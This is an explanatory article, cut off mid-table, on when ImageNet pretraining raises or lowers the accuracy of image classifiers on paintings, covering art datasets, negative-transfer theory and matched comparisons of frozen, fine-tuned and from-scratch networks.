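# When ImageNet pretraining helps or hurts image classifiers on paintings and other out-of-domain images

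## ImageNet pretraining, and what it means for it to help

Pretraining means training a neural network on one large dataset before using it on another task. For image classifiers, that dataset has most often been ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with an object it shows. A museum that wants to sort its digitised paintings by movement seldom has nearly that many labelled images, so the usual practice is to adapt a network pretrained on ImageNet. It is less obvious whether pretraining raises accuracy when the new images look little like photographs. Paintings are a good test because they show many of the same things as photographs but depict them differently.

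### What ImageNet contains

The full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Each category corresponds to a noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English. Researchers who write "ImageNet" usually mean ImageNet-1K, a smaller set of 1,000 categories that has stayed the same since the 2012 edition of a yearly competition. It has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one label. Its makers searched Flickr and other search engines for each category name in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object.

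ImageNet's categories cover animals, plants, foods, tools and environments such as lakesides and valleys. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) list many faults in the labels. Some images of actual tigers are labelled "tiger cat", and they estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one category. For anyone working on paintings, the choice of categories probably matters more than these errors. Dog breeds make up 120 of the categories and over a tenth of the dataset.

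ImageNet contains almost no art because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Some renditions still got into ImageNet. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural images, which preserve fine texture, from renditions, which flatten or simplify it. It labelled 89.2% of ImageNet's training images as natural, 1.2% as renditions and 9.6% as ambiguous. A stricter threshold gives a lower bound of 0.4% for renditions. The 1.2% amounts to about 15,000 images, more than some entire painting datasets. In a de-duplicated set of 200 million web images, of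 the kind newer models are trained on, renditions made up 13.9%.

### Weights, and three ways to reuse them

A neural network turns an image into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the arrangement of the operations is its architecture. InceptionV1, a fairly small network by current standards, has about seven million weights. The weights start random. During training, the program compares the network's answers with the correct labels, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the data, called epochs, the weights hold what the network has learned, and anyone can copy them.

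For present purposes a classifier has two parts. The backbone, with weights θ, turns an image *x* into a list of numbers called features, φ_θ(*x*). A final layer then computes one score per class:

scores(*x*) = *W* φ_θ(*x*) + *b*

where *W* and *b* are the final layer's own weights. A network trained on ImageNet-1K produces 1,000 scores, and none of them is for Cubism. The new task therefore needs a new final layer, and what remains to decide is how to treat θ. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, set out three options.

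With a linear probe, θ keeps its ImageNet values and training changes only *W* and *b*. The backbone's outputs are then frozen features, so the backbone has to process each image only once and training takes little compute. Fine-tuning also starts from the ImageNet values but lets training change θ along with the final layer. A common compromise keeps the first few layers fixed and trains the rest. Training from scratch keeps the architecture but starts θ from random numbers, so the network has to learn everything from the task's own images.

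Even training from scratch borrows something from ImageNet, since it reuses an architecture already proven on image classification. In *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) note that this reuse is arguably a form of transfer. Comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch therefore measures the value of the pretrained weights but not that of the architecture. Art researchers first used frozen features and later moved to fine-tuning, according to the history in Cetinic and She's *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (2021).

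In ordinary, supervised pretraining, the network learns from ImageNet's category labels as well as its images, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Self-supervised pretraining uses only the images. Unless otherwise specified, "ImageNet pretraining" means the supervised kind.

### Training on paintings, or only testing on them

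Two quite different experiments can both pass for transfer from photographs to paintings.

In one setting, researchers train the network on part of a collection of labelled paintings and test it on the rest. ImageNet supplies only the starting weights, so they can measure how much pretraining helps by also training a network from scratch and comparing the two.

In the other case, labels exist only for photographs, so the classifier learns "horse" from photographs and must then recognise horses in paintings. Photographs are the source domain, the kind of image that has training labels, and paintings are the target domain, the kind on which the classifier is tested. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, write the difficulty as *P*_s(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*_t(*X*, *Y*), meaning that the joint distribution of images *X* and labels *Y*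 differs between source and target. In domain adaptation, the network can train on unlabelled target images as well as labelled source images. Peng, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, extend this to several source domains.

Domain generalisation is stricter and withholds the target images altogether. In the definition that Yu and colleagues use, a learner receives labelled data from several training domains and looks for the function *f* that minimises the expected loss

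E_{(x,y)~P_te} [ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

on a test domain *P*_te that differs from all of them. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, argue that art gives this problem a real purpose. One can always collect more photographs, but for a given style of art there may simply not be enough pictures to train on. Their own benchmark uses each kind of image in turn as the test and trains on the others, so a classifier tested on paintings has usually learned from cartoons and sketches as well as photographs.

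ImageNet's role is less clear in this second kind of experiment. It provides the starting weights, but it may also resemble the test images or share their categories, so a good score can result more from the pretraining data than from the labelled source images. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to the standard protocol.

The results of one experiment do not determine the results of the other. If a classifier trained on photographs fails to recognise a painted horse, that is evidence that photographs are a poor substitute for labelled paintings. The same ImageNet weights might still be an excellent starting point for training on labelled paintings.

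### What one can ask about a painting

Art datasets are mostly used for four classification tasks. Style classification assigns a painting to a movement such as Impressionism or Cubism. Artist classification names the painter. Genre classification sorts works into categories such as landscape, portrait and still life. Object classification names what the picture shows, such as a dog, a boat or a chair. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes the difference between style and genre as roughly the difference between form and content. Genre classification is closer to object classification than style classification is, since a work's subject usually determines its genre, according to *Can We Teach Computers to Understand Art?* (2017).

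ImageNet's labels are best suited to classifying paintings by the objects they show. Training on them favours features that distinguish a church from a canoe despite changes in light, colour or background. Finding churches in a collection of paintings requires much the same features. Telling a Monet from a Pissarro requires information about brushwork, palette and composition, all of which can vary while the objects stay the same. Saleh and Elgammal (2015) remark in *Large-scale Classification of Fine-Art Paintings* that the object categories used to train such features are generic and not specific to art. This argument is based only on the labels, however. A network may well learn colour and texture features while learning to recognise objects, and those could work quite well for classifying style.

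ImageNet-1K's categories also don't cover everything that paintings depict. Some art datasets have labels for angels or the crucifixion of Jesus, but ImageNet-1K has no category for either.

Style and artist are also hard to separate in practice. If Monet's paintings appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well on "Impressionism" by recognising Monet. An artist-disjoint split prevents this by putting all of an artist's works in either the training set or the test set.

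Seven datasets appear repeatedly in the experiments. The first four in the table are used mainly for training on labelled art, and the last three are benchmarks for how well models transfer from one kind of image to another.

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Description in |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt | 81,449 | 27 styles, 45 genres, 1,119 artists | Saleh and Elgammal |
| RASTA, drawn from WikiArt | about 80,000 | 25 styles | Gonthier and colleagues |
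| Paintings | 8,629 | 10 common objects, in British paintings | Gonthier and colleagues |
| IconArt | 5,955 | 7 iconographic labels, such as angel | Gonthier and colleagues |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 categories, as photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch | Li and colleagues |
| Office-Home | about 15,500 | 65 everyday objects, as art, clipart, product image and real-world photo | Venkateswara and colleagues |
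| DomainNet | about 600,000 | 345 objects in six domains, including painting, real and quickdraw | Peng and colleagues |

Some of these labels deserve caution. WikiArt is a public website that keeps growing, so two papers that name it may have used different images. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) reports that some WikiArt paintings are wrongly labelled as Symbolism and that the collection leans strongly towards the twentieth century. It also merges the 27 styles into 20. The "Art" part of Office-Home mixes paintings with sketches and ornament. DomainNet's makers collected most of its images by searching the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting", and had two annotators approve each one. Even so, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of the images in its painting domain are photographs, and that at least 5% of those in its photographic domain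 are not.

### The pretraining gain, and four ways of not helping

The pretraining gain is the accuracy a network reaches with pretrained weights minus the accuracy it reaches from scratch:

*G* = *A*_pretrained − *A*_scratch

Both accuracies come from the same test images, and the two networks must have the same architecture, training data for the task and tuning effort. Tuning means searching for good training settings, such as how far each step shifts the weights. A gain below zero is called negative transfer, a term that more generally covers any loss caused by using knowledge from elsewhere. Published art studies have found a positive gain for fine-tuned weights.

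Accuracy gains on easy and hard tasks are not directly comparable. Going from 50% to 51% correct raises the odds of a right answer by about 4%, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. Kornblith and colleagues therefore average the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), across datasets, where *p* is the accuracy.

When a paper reports that pretraining "did not help", the plainest reading is that *G* was zero or negative, meaning the network did no better than it would have if trained from scratch. Only an experiment that includes a run trained from scratch can support that claim.

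Studies often compare ImageNet pretraining with some other pretraining. ImageNet weights may do no better than weights from a larger photograph collection or a set of artworks, while all of them may still do far better than training from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list "pretraining" among the methods they test for robustness, by which they mean a first round of training on a version of ImageNet with some 14 million images. The baseline network without that round had still been trained on ImageNet-1K.

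A third possibility is that frozen features did worse than fine-tuning. Both networks in such a comparison start from ImageNet weights, so the result is evidence about how much those weights need to change for paintings, but not about whether starting from them helped. A network trained from scratch could even do better than the frozen features and worse than the same weights fine-tuned on the same task.

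Finally, pretraining may save training time without changing the network's final accuracy. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) describes this pattern in object detection, the task of drawing boxes around the objects in a photograph. Its argument about fair comparison applies to paintings too. A pretrained network has typically been through ImageNet's million-odd images about a hundred times before the new task begins, and has already learned about edges and textures. A network trained from scratch, starting from random weights, still has to learn these. If both then train for the same short period, the scratch network may not have finished learning, in which case the measured gain from pretraining will be too large. He and colleagues trained their scratch networks for up to three times as long as a typical fine-tuning run, and by their count these had still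 processed far fewer images in total than the pretrained ones.

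## Theory: when knowledge from one task lowers accuracy on another

The pretraining gain can fall below zero, even though a learner could always ignore the extra knowledge. A problem with a single unknown number is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose someone wants to estimate a quantity and has *n* noisy measurements of it, each with variance σ². The average of the measurements has an expected squared error of *s* = σ²/*n*. A source, such as a large study of a similar quantity, supplies a second value that is off by a fixed amount δ. The final estimate is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the source value and 1 − *w* on the measurements. The source then contributes a fixed error of *w*δ and the measurements a random error with variance (1 − *w*)²*s*, so the expected squared error is

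*E*(*w*) = *w*²δ² + (1 − *w*)²*s*

The derivative, 2*w*δ² − 2(1 − *w*)*s*, is zero at the best weight:

*w*\* = *s* / (δ² + *s*)

Without the source, *w* is 0 and the error is *s*, so using the source increases the error when *w*²δ² + (1 − *w*)²*s* > *s*. Expanding the square and dividing by *w* gives *w*(δ² + *s*) > 2*s*, or *w* > 2*w*\*. The source therefore does harm only when its weight is more than twice the optimal weight.

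The table works this out for σ² = 1 and δ = 0.2.

| Measurements *n* | Error without source | Best weight *w*\* | Harm above | Error at *w*\* | Error at *w* = 0.5 | Error at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.50 | never | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0080 | 0.0125 | 0.0400 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.0106 | 0.0400 |

With 25 measurements, giving the source equal weight halves the error compared with using the measurements alone, and even using only the source does no worse than using only the measurements. With 100 measurements, the same weighting raises the error by a quarter, because the source is only as accurate as before while the measurements are now accurate enough without it. The source therefore does harm only when it differs somewhat from the truth, there is enough target data to do well without it, and it is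 given too much weight.

Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derive the same formula for combining a small, reliable sample with a large, possibly biased one. They also calculate that, at the best weight, the large sample adds the equivalent of at most σ²/δ² target measurements (25 in this example), however large it grows. Because this amount is added to *n* rather than multiplying it, it matters mainly when *n* is small.

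In this analogy, the ImageNet weights are the source value and the labelled paintings are the measurements. Frozen features correspond to a large *w*, because the backbone stays the same however many paintings a museum labels. Fine-tuning corresponds to a smaller *w*, which probably shrinks as the collection grows, because more images and longer training move the weights further from where they started. By this reasoning, frozen features should be most useful for small collections, and as collections grow, they should start to lower accuracy before fine-tuning does.

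### Where the analogy stops

A linear probe is not exactly *w* = 1, because its final layer learns from the paintings. A backbone also has millions of weights, and the number of unknowns matters. With one unknown, no method of choosing *w* from the data can beat the plain average of the measurements at every value of δ. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable data-chosen weight does beat the regression equivalent of that average, however large the bias, when there are five or more regression coefficients, Gaussian noise and at least ten more observations than coefficients. The advantage is small when the bias is large, but a distant source need not be harmful if the method can detect the distance.

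Reliance on pretraining also varies in more than one way. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each input coordinate is multiplied by its own weights in two successive layers. Many solutions fit the training data equally well, and the scale of the initial weights determines which one fine-tuning reaches. In their theory, a solution can favour coordinates that mattered during pretraining and can favour using only a few coordinates, but it cannot do both fully.

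They describe four regimes. Fine-tuning may reuse the pretrained features with little change, learn a small set of new ones, or do some of each. In the fourth regime, which occurs when the initial weights or the new final layer are too large, the result does not depend on pretraining. To test the theory on a real network, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random pairs. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning. How much a network gains from pretraining can therefore depend on how it was initialised as well as on the images.

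Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) prove in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* that strong pretraining can prolong the early search phase of fine-tuning even when the two tasks are well aligned. They study low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Their proof is for a single-index model, whose output depends on one direction in the input, trained on each example once. He and colleagues described the opposite effect in object detection, where pretraining saved time. If training stops early, the delay could look like a loss of accuracy even if δ is small.

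### A definition of negative transfer

Early descriptions of negative transfer were informal. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with discovering it. They concluded that transfer "may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar", which leaves open what the performance should be compared with.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, settle this by running the same algorithm twice. Let *A* be a training algorithm, *S* the source data, *T* the target data, and *R* the expected loss on the target distribution. Negative transfer occurs when

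*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) > *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

where ∅ means that the algorithm receives no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) applies the definition to pretrained models, with training from scratch as the comparison. If the loss is simply the share of wrong answers, the gap is then the pretraining gain with its sign reversed, −*G*.

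Wang and colleagues explain why the same algorithm must be compared with and without the source data. If one compared the best algorithm that has the source data with the best one that lacks it, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm that has the source data can ignore it. If one instead compared a particular transfer method with the best possible target-only method, the transfer method could count as negative transfer merely for being weak, even if it never used the source.

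They also tested how distance and target labels affect the gap. The source images were product photographs from Amazon and the target images were photographs taken with an SLR camera, both showing the same 31 kinds of object. They used DANN, which trains features so that a second classifier cannot distinguish source images from target images. To make the source less useful, they distorted each source image with probability ε and, independently, gave it a random label with the same probability. The table shows the gap in percentage points, where positive numbers mean harm.

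| Target training images with labels | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

The pattern is close to that of the weighted average. Without target labels, even a badly damaged source was better than none, but with half the target images labelled, an undamaged source lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. These figures measure the effect of adding the Amazon photographs, not the effect of pretraining, because the networks trained with and without those photographs all started from ImageNet weights.

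Distorting the images alone did much less damage. In a test between two very similar sets of photographs, Wang and colleagues distorted every source image with random noise but kept the labels correct, and found no negative transfer when 30% of the target images were labelled. This is mildly encouraging for recognising objects in paintings, where a horse looks different from one in a photograph but has the same label. However, random noise is a poor imitation of brushwork, so the result may not apply to paintings.

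ADDA, which can match the domains' features more closely because it has a separate backbone for each, had a larger average gap than DANN on the damaged data. *Transferability in Deep Learning* describes this as a general dilemma, in which methods that gain more from a related source tend to lose more from an unrelated one.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Computing the negative transfer gap requires labelled target images and two training runs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, instead limit the error in advance. Their theorem concerns a classifier that learns from photographs and then has to work on paintings. It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a horse. For every classifier *h* in a chosen class of classifiers *H*,

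ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

The first term on the right, ε_S(*h*), is the share of source images that *h* misclassifies. The second is half the divergence between the domains. The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in *H*, between how often the two disagree on photographs and how often they disagree on paintings, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in *H* can reach. If no classifier in *H* can recognise horses in both photographs and paintings, λ is large and a low error on photographs doesn't guarantee a low error on paintings.

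The bound follows from three inequalities. Let *h*\* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on photographs and paintings. The error rate of *h* on paintings is at most that of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate on photographs by at most half the divergence. On photographs, the two can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates on photographs.

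The divergence can be estimated without knowing what any picture shows. One labels every photograph 0 and every painting 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its error *e*. With equal numbers of each, the estimate is

*d* ≈ 2(1 − 2*e*)

A classifier that can only guess has *e* = 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0, and perfect separation gives 2. The estimate tends to be too low because it comes from one imperfect classifier and because the theorem uses a somewhat larger divergence than the one this procedure measures.

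Suppose a horse classifier is wrong on 5% of photographs, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 3% of photographs and 5% of paintings, so that λ = 0.08. If photographs and paintings are hard to tell apart, with *e* = 0.4, the divergence is 0.4 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.33. If they are easy to tell apart, with *e* = 0.1, the divergence is 1.6 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.93. A guarantee that the horse classifier is wrong on at most 93% of paintings is useless, since tossing a coin would be wrong on half.

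The actual error may be far below a bound of 93%. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in *H*, and the features that separate the domains may be irrelevant to the task. For example, visible canvas texture could distinguish nearly every painting from a photograph without making horses any harder to recognise. Measured distances between ImageNet and art domains therefore indicate how different the images are, not how much accuracy a classifier will lose.

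Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews by training linear classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then applying them to other types of product. Errors were higher for more distant products, and the theoretical curves had much the same shape as the measured ones. But the theoretical curves were "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error", and for two of the product types the distance term alone was well above one half. They also left out λ, which they judged to be small for reviews. Estimating λ properly requires labelled target data, and with enough of that there would be little need for transfer.

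A second theorem covers training on source and target data together, with an adjustable weight on the source. Once there are enough labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when that weight is exactly zero, even if the supply of source data is unlimited. With values chosen to resemble the review data, this happens at about 3,130 target examples. In the weighted average, *w*\* gets small but never reaches zero. The results differ because the source's bias adds a term proportional to *w* in this bound but to *w*² in the squared error, so a very small *w* adds almost nothing to the squared error. The threshold of 3,130 does not carry over to paintings, because it depends on the classifier's capacity, and a deep network has far more capacity than a linear classifier of word counts.

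### Theorems about pretrained models

The bound does not cover fine-tuning to new labels. It relates one classifier's errors on two domains and assumes that the task is the same in both. ImageNet has no categories for styles of painting, so there is no joint classifier whose error could serve as λ. The bound also does not account for starting weights. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue more broadly that domain adaptation theory cannot properly account for the errors of pretrained models, and that researchers need new tools. For instance, some of the theory's similarity measures become infinite when source and target data barely overlap.

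Their alternative, which they call caulking, keeps the early and late parts of a pretrained model fixed and trains a small adapter between them. In their example, if the features of beds in photographs and in clip art differ only by a rotation and a shift, an adapter needs far fewer examples to learn that difference than a new network needs to learn what a bed looks like. They prove that if more pretraining data make a simpler adapter sufficient, then more pretraining data also make the error fall faster as target examples are added. The theorem is about regression and assumes that some adapter makes the pretrained model fit the target, so it can explain why pretraining helps but not when it does harm.

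Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, do give a condition for harm. Their method fits the target data while penalising distance from one or more pretrained models, and the strength of the penalty acts much like *w*. The comparison is with well-tuned ridge regression, which uses no source and pulls all coefficients towards zero. For a single pretrained model, transfer helps if

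σ_η² + *d*σ_ξ² / (|*d* − *ñ*| − 1) < *b*

where *d* is the number of coefficients, *ñ* the number of source examples, σ_ξ² the noise in the source data, σ_η² the difference between the two tasks and *b* the overall size of the true target coefficients. The left side adds up the ways in which the source can mislead. In effect, the pretrained model has to be a better first guess than zero. The second term becomes very large when *ñ* is close to *d*, so a source model with about as many coefficients as training examples is a particularly bad choice, even for a closely related task.

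Using more pretrained models makes the condition for avoiding negative transfer easier to meet and can remove negative transfer altogether. But if each model has more coefficients than training examples, its estimates are too small on average, and adding more such models does not reduce the error to the lowest possible level unless the estimates are rescaled. The proofs assume Gaussian source data with equal variance in every direction, and the condition for avoiding negative transfer also assumes a simple relation between the tasks. This condition depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, so it explains negative transfer but cannot be used to predict it for a given collection.

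Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, analyse actual weight transfer, in a convolutional network with two layers. Each artificial image consists of a patch of signal and a patch of noise. The signal is *u* + *v*₁ in the first task and *u* + *v*₂ in the second, so *u* is what the tasks share. The second network inherits a fraction α of its filters from the first, starts the rest at random, and then trains all of them. Whether this helps depends largely on

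Γ = α² *N*₁ ‖*u*‖⁴ / (σ₁² σ₂² *d*)

where *N*₁ is the number of examples in the first task, σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels in the two tasks and *d* is the dimension of a patch. If Γ is large and the second task has too little data to learn from alone, transfer lowers the error from at least 10% to nearly the minimum. If the second task has plenty of data, both networks do well.

Transfer lowers accuracy when *u* is weak compared with the full signal of the second task and the first task has much more or much cleaner data. Training on the first task then produces large weights that respond little to anything useful in the second task and amplify the second task's noise. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in the first task and 100 in the second, transfer lowered accuracy when the tasks shared no signal. The reported experiments with real photographs showed only gains. On 20 classes of CIFAR-100,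 a ResNet-34 reached 68.35% from scratch, 70.95% with layers from a network trained on 40 other classes, and 80.35% with layers from one trained on 80.

This result seems to contradict the weighted average, in which more target data make harm more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' model, the risk of harm is greatest when target data are scarce relative to source data. The models differ because a fixed *w* keeps the source's influence constant, while fine-tuning on enough data can overwrite the inherited weights. For a large art collection, harm from too much target data is therefore more of a concern with frozen features than with fine-tuning. The theorem covers only shallow networks and artificial images, so it supports this conclusion only loosely.

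In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a two-layer network for a single step to tell classes apart, then freeze its features and analyze how well they separate classes absent from training. In the limit where the network's width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, the features have two main components. One comes from the random starting weights. The other depends on a new image *x* only through the products β·*x*, where each β is a direction that separates two of the training classes. If the new images are at right angles to every β, training does not help tell them apart, and only the random features remain.

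Similarity to the training classes can also hurt. Closer alignment with β makes two new classes easier to separate if they fall on opposite sides of a training boundary, but harder if they fall on the same side. Style classification could well have this problem. A Monet and a Pissarro of the same riverbank may both resemble one ImageNet category, and features trained to recognise that category would then tend to move their representations closer together.

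Yoo and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing. They measured how often an unseen image's nearest neighbour, judged by its features, belonged to the same class. Features usually worked best on the kind of object they had been trained on. Adding all of ImageNet's classes to the training data gave no clear advantage over adding only the related ones. Removing test classes that shared a training class with another test class raised the score by an average of 2.31 percentage points more than removing the same number at random.

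## Controlled comparisons on paintings

The controlled comparisons on art date from 2016 to 2021 and use convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image in successive layers. In every matched pair of networks, fine-tuning ImageNet weights gave higher accuracy than training from scratch. Frozen ImageNet weights gave mixed results, and in one case did far worse than random starting weights.

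### Fine-tuning against training from scratch

The largest set of pairs is in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, by a team from Rutgers University and the College of Charleston. They sorted 76,921 WikiArt paintings into 20 styles, using 85% for training, 9.5% for validation and 5.5% (about 4,200 paintings) for testing. They used AlexNet (five convolutional layers), VGG (13 convolutional layers) and ResNet, whose shortcuts between layers allow much greater depth.

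They also made a "+2" version of each network. After the first round of training, they inserted two narrower layers before the output and trained again, which made the network's internal representation easier to interpret. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | 58.2 | – |
| AlexNet+2 | 47.2 | 58.3 | 11.1 |
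| VGG | 51.6 | 60.1 | 8.5 |
| VGG+2 | 55.2 | 62.8 | 7.6 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 45.0 | – | – |
| ResNet, 152 layers | – | 63.7 | – |
| ResNet+2, 50 layers | 48.0 | – | – |
| ResNet+2, 152 layers | – | 60.2 | – |

The paper reports an improvement from pretraining of "7% to 18%". The lower figure matches VGG+2. The upper figure must come from comparing a 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch with a fine-tuned 152-layer ResNet, so it mixes the effects of pretraining and depth. The three matched pairs show gains of 7.6 to 11.1 points. With about 4,200 test paintings, the sampling error on each accuracy is roughly 0.8 points, far too small to explain these gains.

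The second round of training raised VGG's accuracy by 3.6 points when the network was trained from scratch and by 2.7 points when it was pretrained. The scratch network may not have finished learning after the first round, which He and colleagues warned can happen in object detection. But the extra layers also changed the architecture, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Depth helped only the pretrained networks. Among networks trained from scratch, the 50-layer ResNet was less accurate than the much shallower AlexNet+2, while the best fine-tuned network had 152 layers. The likely reason is that some 65,000 paintings are too few to train a deep network from scratch. Lecoutre, Negrevergne and Yger (2017), who assembled the RASTA dataset, report in *Recognizing Art Style Automatically in painting with deep learning* that their 50-layer ResNet overfit when trained from scratch. It classified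 over 90% of its training paintings correctly but did no better than other networks on the validation paintings. Pretraining may therefore help partly by making deeper networks usable.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a 2016 paper by Tan and colleagues, includes a matched comparison for genre. On ten genres such as portrait and landscape, AlexNet reached 69.29% when trained from scratch and 74.14% after fine-tuning, according to *Can We Teach Computers to Understand Art?* This 4.9-point gain is less than half the gain the Rutgers team measured for AlexNet+2 on style.

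Pretraining helped less with genre than with style, although ImageNet's object labels would lead one to expect the opposite. Genre was the easier task, which left less room for improvement, but the gain was also smaller in log odds (0.24 for genre, 0.45 for style). The comparison is weak because the two studies differ in training procedure, number of classes and choice of paintings. Still, it doesn't support the idea that pretraining on object labels helps less with style than with subject matter.

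### The same weights, frozen and fine-tuned

Gonthier and colleagues tested four versions of one small network, InceptionV1, on the 25 styles of RASTA. Top-1 accuracy is the share of paintings for which the network scores the right style highest, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right style is among its five highest-scoring styles.

| Treatment | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Top-1 minus scratch |
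|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights frozen, new final layer | 30.95 | 74.10 | −14.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 45.29 | 84.67 | 0 |
| Low ImageNet layers frozen, the rest from scratch | 50.35 | 88.42 | +5.1 |
| ImageNet weights fine-tuned | 55.18 | 91.06 | +9.9 |

The same ImageNet weights were 14.3 points worse than random starting weights when frozen, but 9.9 points better when fine-tuned. Someone who tested only the frozen features could have concluded that ImageNet pretraining lowers accuracy on paintings. The result fits the weighted-average theory above, in which too much weight on a distant source does harm.

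The low layers alone provided about half of the gain, even though they stayed frozen. These layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which paintings and photographs share. In this version, the upper layers started from random weights and learned from paintings.

The training settings differed between rows. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 20 epochs without augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). They trained the from-scratch network for up to 200 epochs on random crops, with extra classifiers attached to its middle layers, and they report that it needed the longer training and some augmentation to reach 45.29%. They also trained the version with frozen low layers for up to 200 epochs, but used small shifts and flips and a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes.

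These differences mostly favour the scratch network, so they are unlikely to have created the gain. Even so, 200 passes through about 70,000 training paintings come to 14 million image views, about a ninth of what a network typically receives in ImageNet pretraining. The scratch network had also learned something the others had not, since averaging its predictions with those of the fine-tuned network and the one with frozen low layers raised top-1 accuracy to 58.76%.

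Frozen ImageNet features sometimes do better than training from scratch. In experiments by Lecoutre and colleagues, also on 25 WikiArt styles, a 50-layer ResNet with frozen ImageNet weights reached 49.4% and did better on the validation paintings than the same architecture trained from scratch. In *Can We Teach Computers to Understand Art?*, frozen AlexNet features reached 59.05% on 26 genres, compared with 53.02% for AlexNet trained from scratch.

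The disagreement probably has two causes. First, frozen backbones vary widely in quality. On the 25 styles, InceptionV1 reached 30.95%, AlexNet 37.8% and the 50-layer ResNet 49.4%. Second, the scratch runs were not equally good. Lecoutre and colleagues' ResNet overfitted when trained from scratch, fitting its training paintings closely without improving on new ones, whereas Gonthier and colleagues used augmentation to limit overfitting. Whether frozen features beat a network trained from scratch therefore depends on both networks, and a result for one backbone is weak evidence about another.

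### What freezing costs for different labels

*Deep Transfer Learning for Art Classification Problems* (Sabatelli et al., 2018) compared frozen and fine-tuned ImageNet weights on the collection of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, which includes prints, porcelain and other objects as well as paintings. The networks classified each object by material (206 labels), type (1,054 labels, such as print or sculpture) and maker (1,196 labels). Each task had between 82,000 and 112,000 images, and all networks used the same training, validation and test split. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, frozen first and fine-tuned second.

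| Network | Material | Type | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 87.69 → 92.13 | 74.80 → 90.67 | 10.92 → 51.43 |
| Inception-V3 | 88.24 → 92.10 | 72.96 → 91.03 | under 10 → 51.73 |
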